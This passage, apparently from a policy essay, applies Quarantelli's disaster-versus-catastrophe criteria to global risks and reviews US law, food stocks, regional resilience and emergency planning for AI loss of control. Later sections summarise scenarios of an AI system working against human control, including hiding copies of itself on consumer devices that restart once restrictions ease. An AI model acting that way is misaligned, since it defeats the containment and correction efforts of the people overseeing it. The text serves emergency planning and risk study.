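Even if the regional grid collapse killed few people, it would have most of the features Quarantelli attributes to catastrophes. A government that planned for it as an ordinary disaster would be relying on help from neighbouring areas that had also lost power. But if 50 million people live in the region, they are about 0.6% of humanity, so the event could not reach the 10% threshold even if all of them died. In Bostrom's classification, it is local and, for most people, endurable.

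Slow erosion of human influence is the opposite case. If it ended in permanent disempowerment, it would be an existential catastrophe, but it might never look like a catastrophe in Quarantelli's sense. Shops would be open, the power would be on, and officials would still go to work every day, although they would have lost their influence.

A pandemic could also pass the 10% threshold over several years without stopping all services at once anywhere. Most towns might then show fewer of Quarantelli's marks of a catastrophe than they would in the blackout. This is less certain, because losing a tenth of the staff at every hospital and power company would probably stop many services.

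The schemes differ most on how to classify a situation in which an AI has gained a decisive advantage but has not yet hurt anyone. The 2016 model assumes that such an advantage is not in itself a major global catastrophe, though its authors do not commit to that view. Sienicki and Sienicki would class it as an existential catastrophe if people had permanently lost their influence. It might have one of the features on Quarantelli's list if officials could no longer do their jobs.

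Deaths and lost potential are a better measure than the six marks for deciding which events most need preventing, since the marks rank a regional blackout above permanent disempowerment. The marks are more useful for planning a response, where the number of deaths is a poor guide to whether outside help can arrive.

### Intent, slow onset and extinction

Quarantelli based his criteria for catastrophes on consensus events and set aside conflict events such as riots and terrorist attacks. In the SSRC essay, he noted that scholars disagreed about whether conflict events were disasters, and he left open whether some might be catastrophes. As far as he knew, nobody had yet argued that they might be, though emergency planners often seemed to think of a biological or nuclear attack that way.

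Quarantelli's criteria for a catastrophe describe effects, so they can probably be used to classify attacks too. For example, a hospital and the next town can both be without power whether a storm or an attacker cut the lines. However, field studies of storms and earthquakes are a weaker guide to the response when there is an adversary.

Loss of control is also hard to classify. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that an AI system can do great harm without being hostile, simply by pursuing a badly specified goal. That would not be a conflict event, because nobody would intend the harm. But if the system worked around each attempt to stop it, responders would face much the same problem as with a human enemy. Whether the source of harm adapts to the response therefore matters more for planning than whether it intends harm.

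Slow-onset events are harder to classify. Pouresmaeil and colleagues associate the emphasis on rapid onset with definitions of disaster that followed the Second World War, and later researchers have questioned that emphasis. Hsu (2019), in *Must disasters be rapidly occurring?*, argues for a wider range of timescales. *Not All Disasters Are Disasters* mentions the Dust Bowl, the American drought and soil erosion of the 1930s, to show how widely events called disasters can differ. Liu and colleagues add that past civilizations often declined slowly, which is why they write of "boring" apocalypses.

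One could check Quarantelli's criteria for a catastrophe every few years instead of once after impact. This works for the criteria about officials and neighbours, whose ability to help can decline gradually, but not for the sudden stop of everyday functions, which may never happen. Repeated checks also need a baseline, and people may forget what their institutions could once do.

A better answer is to treat slow erosion as growing vulnerability and use Quarantelli's marks to ask what would happen if a shock came now. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) similarly describes society entering a "state of vulnerability", which a catalyst then turns into actual loss of control. It rates a world in which the catalyst never comes as highly improbable, but that probability depends on how long the vulnerability lasts. If a catalyst had a 2% chance of appearing each year, the chance of at least one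 would be about 18% over 10 years and 64% over 50. This answer doesn't cover erosion that leads to permanent disempowerment without any shock, and Quarantelli's marks are the wrong tool for that case.

The marks assume that somebody survives to need help, so they are useless for an event that kills everyone at once. But most extinction scenarios have stages, and the marks apply to the early ones, while there are still people who could help each other. In the scenario by Tonn and Stiefel that Sundaram and Mani summarise, a trigger brings down food and health systems, civilization collapses into scattered enclaves, and the last survivors die because they can't adapt to a later natural disaster. Sienicki and Sienicki likewise argue that anyone who predicts extinction must explain why dispersed populations would all fail to survive.

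## Planning for recovery when no region is left to help

Quarantelli wanted planners to use his distinction. He wrote in the SSRC essay that planning for catastrophes should differ in some ways from planning for even major disasters, at every stage from mitigation to recovery. His advice mostly covers the period from just before impact to the start of recovery. Planners have to look to other researchers for guidance on a long recovery or on recovery from a worldwide event.

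### Quarantelli's planning advice

Some principles of disaster planning also apply to catastrophes. Crisis tasks should stay as close as possible to what people do every day, since people respond better when the work is familiar. Planning should also start with local people and work upwards. Quarantelli thought this approach was good for disasters and even better for catastrophes.

A catastrophe also requires far more improvisation than a disaster, because more happens that nobody planned for. People can improvise and still do familiar tasks if they use their normal skills in abnormal conditions, as when a nurse treats patients in a school gym.

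During Katrina, people in hospitals, hotels and the French Quarter made their own decisions, and this continued as residents returned. Reporters kept asking who was in charge, but Quarantelli thought the question made little sense because nobody could have controlled so many separate decisions. He called the incident command system, the standard American way of organising a response under one commander, "a dubious arrangement even for disasters" and even less suitable for catastrophes. His account of Katrina doesn't show that the decentralised decisions were good, but he adds that earlier disaster research had found that command and control worked badly.

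He also suggested looking for further differences between disasters and catastrophes by checking what local planners assume will still be in place at impact. They almost always plan for a disaster rather than a catastrophe. For example, hospital planners preparing for a power cut might assume that the generators will start, a supplier will deliver fuel, staff can drive in, and a nearby hospital will take some of the patients. If the whole region loses power, the generators may still start, but the fuel delivery and the other hospital's help become doubtful. The planners then have to find substitutes or accept that the plan works for only a few days.

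### What American planners did with the idea

In March 2008, FEMA's national training centre developed a course on catastrophe readiness. According to *The Characteristics of Catastrophes and Their Social Evolution*, the first session of the course covered the differences between disasters and catastrophes. By then a committee of the House of Representatives had concluded that the Department of Homeland Security was strengthening the wrong policy by federalizing the response to a possible catastrophe, a conclusion close to Quarantelli's view.

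Local governments have less reason to prepare. The trade journal DomPrep points out that a town can pay to plan for a rare event that then happens somewhere else. This is a fair excuse for not preparing for hurricanes, but a weaker one for a worldwide event, which would reach every town.

The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, in Title 6 of the U.S. Code, defines a catastrophic incident by casualties, damage, mass evacuations or severe disruption in an area. Such an incident may also exceed local resources or interrupt emergency services, but it doesn't have to. The 1985 Mexico City earthquake would probably qualify because of its death toll, although Quarantelli classed it as a disaster, not a catastrophe.

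The Act's planning requirements are much closer to his idea. The Secretary of Homeland Security must add an annex to each federal operational plan, with a strategy for keeping civilians safe and meeting their basic needs. The U.S. Code lists what the strategy has to assume:

- Several levels of critical infrastructure are offline or destroyed, possibly including transport, communications, energy, health care and water.
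- State, local, tribal and territorial governments are equally affected or largely inoperable.
- The emergency has exceeded the response capabilities of state, local and tribal governments.
- The military is busy with an armed or cyber conflict, or for some other reason can't add much.

This is roughly Quarantelli's method, with the answers written into law. The strategy must include partnerships with allied nations for relief supplies, but the list doesn't require planners to assume that those allies have been hit too. The list also doesn't include the loss of the federal government itself.

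It is unclear whether the department has written the annex. FEMA must test the strategy in an exercise within a year of the annex's completion, and the department must report to Congress within a year of the exercise. If there is no annex, neither deadline has started.

FEMA may also have fewer resources. In May 2026 the Nevada Office of Emergency Management (2026) told a state commission that the federal government now expected states to take responsibility for their disasters, and that FEMA would help "only for truly significant events". The same briefing listed cuts to FEMA's response force, though the higher threshold could in principle let the agency concentrate on catastrophes. The Congressional Research Service's *FEMA’s Role in Federal Management of Non-Stafford Act Incidents* also raises the question of whether FEMA will keep the capacity to coordinate the federal response to major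 incidents.

### When a whole country, or the world, is hit

The Act's assumption about the military is sensible even in peacetime. British doctrine treats military aid to civil authorities as a last resort, after the emergency services of neighbouring regions and other local public services. The UK's armed forces make up under 0.3% of the population, with between 130,000 and 190,000 people depending on whether one counts those in training. According to the doctrine, their whole engineering capacity is about that of a medium-sized town. They also rely on civilian industry for much of their own engineering and logistics, so they could hardly replace it.

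The armed forces could offer a large number of organised people who are used to solving practical problems in isolated and difficult places. They might save individual communities, but they would not restore a national grid. Military relief work overseas looks more impressive, partly because it draws on industry in unaffected countries.

A worldwide event could remove that support too. As Baum (2018) notes in *Resilience to Global Catastrophe*, a catastrophe in one region leaves other regions able to help it recover. Trade lets distant populations send aid, but it also relies on just-in-time supply chains, in which one failure can spread around the world. Historical collapses, such as those of the Akkadian Empire and the Old Kingdom of Egypt, were regional and happened in much simpler economies. Nobody knows how large a shock would cause the global economy to collapse permanently.

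Maher and Baum (2013), in *Adaptation to and recovery from global catastrophe*, consider survivors who might live in small, isolated communities without trade and would then have to rebuild on their own. Maher and Baum propose listing the environmental stresses on these communities, such as dust that blocks sunlight and ruins harvests, and the social stresses, such as the loss of institutions and shared knowledge. Planners can then prepare for each stress, for example by stockpiling food where people are likely to survive or by creating libraries built to outlast the event. Maher and Baum call their analysis preliminary, and their main environmental examples are asteroids, supervolcanoes and nuclear winter. An AI-driven event might not affect the climate and might mostly damage institutions and supply chains.

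Baum gives estimates of the minimum viable population for humans, the smallest isolated group with a high chance (usually 90%) of surviving for many generations. They range from 150 to 40,000 people, who would have to live in one place and be able to have children. Even the higher figure is about 0.0005% of humanity. But this is a threshold for avoiding extinction, not for recovery, because a group that survives for generations might never rebuild a power station.

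Existing food stocks could feed the world for an estimated 4 to 7 months if food production stopped. If production fell by 20%, the world would be short by about 2.4 months' worth of food each year, and the stocks would cover the gap for roughly 1.7 to 2.9 years. Feeding people the crops that now go to livestock would stretch supplies further. These estimates assume that people can still move the food to those who need it. After an event that disabled computers but left farms untouched, transport would probably be a tighter limit than the amount of food, and the location of the stocks would matter as much as their size.

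Some philosophers and risk researchers argue that human extinction is in a different class from any lesser global catastrophe, because survivors of a lesser catastrophe would eventually recover. Baum objects that this argument assumes a full recovery, and cites a 2018 study, on which he was lead author, that found no empirical support for the assumption. No global civilization has collapsed before, so the evidence doesn't show that recovery would fail either. Given this uncertainty, planners should not assume that recovery would happen by itself.

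### Which regions would cope best

If some places kept functioning, they could provide the outside aid that was always available in Quarantelli's catastrophes. A 2026 review, *No Place to Hide?*, searched 152 documents for such places. Jehn, its lead author, summarises the results for three groups of hazards: those that block sunlight, those that destroy infrastructure (including large-scale cyberattacks), and pandemics.

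The documents mention Australia as resilient more often than any other country. Evidence of resilience to all three groups exists only for Australia, New Zealand and Japan. These counts partly reflect which countries researchers study, and the review included any factor mentioned even once. All three countries depend on trade, and Jehn concludes that nowhere is a complete refuge.

The best protection against large cyberattacks and other losses of infrastructure is low reliance on complex technology and long supply chains. Farms that use few manufactured inputs should keep producing about as much as before. Operators can run older power grids by hand, as they did in Ukraine. But low-input farms produce less food to begin with, so the regions that lost least might have little to spare for others.

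Islands' isolation can protect them in a pandemic, but it would also put them far from help after a loss of infrastructure. During Covid-19, islands had 64.8 excess deaths per 100,000 people, compared with 194.3 elsewhere.

Good government and decentralisation are more useful, since both help against every hazard in the review and countries can change them. This agrees with Quarantelli's preference for planning from the ground up, although Jehn drew on a different literature. The review does not treat AI as a separate hazard, and its results probably apply best to AI-driven cyberattacks and pandemics. An AI system that people had lost control of might reach Australia as fast as anywhere else with an internet connection.

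### AI in the US risk assessment

The 2022 Act also required an assessment of global catastrophic risk, and the Department of Homeland Security commissioned it from RAND, a research organisation. RAND's *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* covers AI, asteroids and comets, climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and supervolcanoes. Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) looked for ways to improve response and recovery for each of the six, and listed some for every risk except AI. They judged such measures "inapplicable" to AI because it could lead to a global catastrophe by so many undefined pathways that reviewing ways to recover was impractical.

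This conclusion is hard to reconcile with the rest of the assessment. Willis and colleagues describe AI mainly as an amplifier of other risks, including nuclear war and pandemics. For nuclear war they recommend stocks of food and medicine and plans for continuity of government, which would be just as useful if an AI system had helped to start the war. They also say that civil defence and social resilience would help with many and possibly all of the risks they studied, and that planners facing deep uncertainty need plans that work across a wide range of scenarios. Planners can ask how a city would get water if its control systems failed, even if they don't know what would cause the failure.

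CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the same uncertainty. It recommended making policymakers more aware of AI scenarios and responding to them quickly.

### Emergency plans for AI incidents

Several other groups have worked on emergency planning for AI since 2024. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) examined whether the US government could detect and prepare for urgent AI-related threats to national security, including loss of control. In February 2025, China released a national emergency plan that lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes, cyberattacks and epidemics, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025). *The Loss of Control Playbook* notes that loss of control also appears in a California law, a US Senate bill and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

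In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found that governments and companies had no common framework for loss of control and no clear threshold for when an incident should trigger an emergency response. They recommend a shared definition, regular exercises, reporting rules, and containment measures that people can use quickly. They group their recommendations under detection, escalation, and containment and mitigation, with no separate heading for recovery.

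Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, proposes a framework only for incidents in which regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. It leaves out detection, verification and most of the international side. The framework divides incidents into accidental ones, such as many AI systems interacting too fast for people to supervise, and adversarial ones, in which a system works against human control. For accidental incidents, Gruetzemacher recommends automatic circuit breakers like those that halt stock trading in a crash. For adversarial incidents, officials would escalate in deliberate steps and keep each step in place until they had verified that the threat was gone.

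### Why recovery could be harder than after a hurricane

Crews can start repairs once a hurricane has passed, but an AI system outside human control might still be running. Gruetzemacher therefore puts two stages before recovery. In the first, containment, responders cut the system off from what it needs, such as data centres, networks, robots, factories and electricity. In the second, they remove the threat, because otherwise it could return when they reconnect everything.

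In one of Gruetzemacher's examples, a system has hidden copies of itself on many consumer devices, along with a small program that monitors the news and restarts the system once restrictions ease. This is speculative, and a system spread across consumer devices would run very slowly. But responders would have a problem even without finding such a copy if they could not rule one out.

Containment also does damage. The mildest measures affect at most one data centre. More severe ones restrict networks and computing across a country or beyond, and the most severe shut down power and production, which could disrupt food, water and medical care for billions of people. Gruetzemacher suggests using each level only when the harm from the incident exceeds the harm the measure would do. It would be better to count only the harm still to come, since a shutdown cannot undo what has already happened.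 Suppose a shutdown would cause 100 units of harm and would prevent 1,000 if the threat were real. It would be justified if the chance of a real threat were above 10%. If stockpiles and backup systems cut the harm from the shutdown to 40, the threshold would fall to 4%. Preparing for recovery can therefore change when a shutdown is justified, although a lower threshold would also mean more shutdowns over false alarms.

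Responders may also depend on the systems that have failed. After a hurricane, crews arrive from elsewhere with working radios, trucks and fuel cards. If the networks these depend on were down everywhere, crews could not mobilise in the same way. Gruetzemacher expects that even days without digital infrastructure could cause severe supply shocks. In one of the accidental scenarios, people have relied on AI for so long that they have lost the skills to manage without it. Quarantelli's advice to stay close to everyday practice would then hinder recovery, because everyday practice would be to use the AI, and manual methods would help only if staff still practised them.

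His advice on decentralisation needs a similar qualification. Communities could still decide for themselves how to share food, care for the sick and repair wells. But one town that restored its network too early could restart the threat for everyone, so a plan would have to combine local control of relief with some central control of reconnection. The central authority would have to enforce its decisions while ordinary communications were down.

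The table applies Quarantelli's method of listing assumptions to three cases. The last column is inferred and describes a severe case, in which a worldwide loss of control is still under way.

| A local plan assumes that | Catastrophe in one region | Strategy under the 2022 Act | Worldwide AI incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local officials can work | often false | must assume false | often false |
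| Power and communications return soon | often false | must assume false | false if people have to keep them off |
| Neighbouring communities can help | false | must assume false | false |
| The armed forces can help | true | must assume mostly false | partly true |
| Other countries can help | true | relies on it | probably false |
| The cause has stopped | usually true | not required, as a conflict may be under way | false |

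The 2022 Act covers the first four rows well. An AI incident would differ most in the last two, which recovery planners have worked on least. Even Gruetzemacher, who wants a recovery judged by both its speed and whether it preserves people's future options, says little about who would carry it out.

### Prevention and resilience

One objection to this planning is that people who expect to recover may try less hard to prevent the event, a problem known as moral hazard. Critics of civil defence made this argument in the Cold War, fearing that governments with good shelters would be more willing to fight a nuclear war. Baum replies that a global catastrophe seems so horrible that better preparation is unlikely to make anyone accept one, but adds that nobody has studied the question rigorously. His reply is more convincing about the public than about an AI company under competitive pressure,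 which might cite good emergency plans as a reason to release a risky system.

There are better reasons to put prevention first. In the formula that Sienicki and Sienicki use, halving the chance of a civilization-scale catastrophe lowers the existential risk from it by the same amount as halving the chance that recovery fails. But prevention spares people the event itself, which could kill hundreds of millions even if the survivors rebuilt everything. Recovery planning does nothing about slow disempowerment. Jehn, who studies resilience, also prefers prevention wherever it is possible.

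The case for resilience is that prevention may fail, and very few people are working on what to do if it does. Gruetzemacher adds that resilience is politically easier than slowing AI development and technically less uncertain than alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The political claim looks optimistic, since Gruetzemacher reports that no state has acted on the research into feeding people after a global catastrophe. Gruetzemacher also argues that strong preparations might deter an AI system from trying to take control, but this depends on how such a system would weigh its chances, which nobody knows.

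The most practical argument for these measures is that many would also help after a solar storm, a pandemic or an ordinary cyberattack. These include food stocks, hand-operated backups for the grid and water supply, and agreements about trade in an emergency. A government could justify them without settling how likely an AI-driven global catastrophe is.
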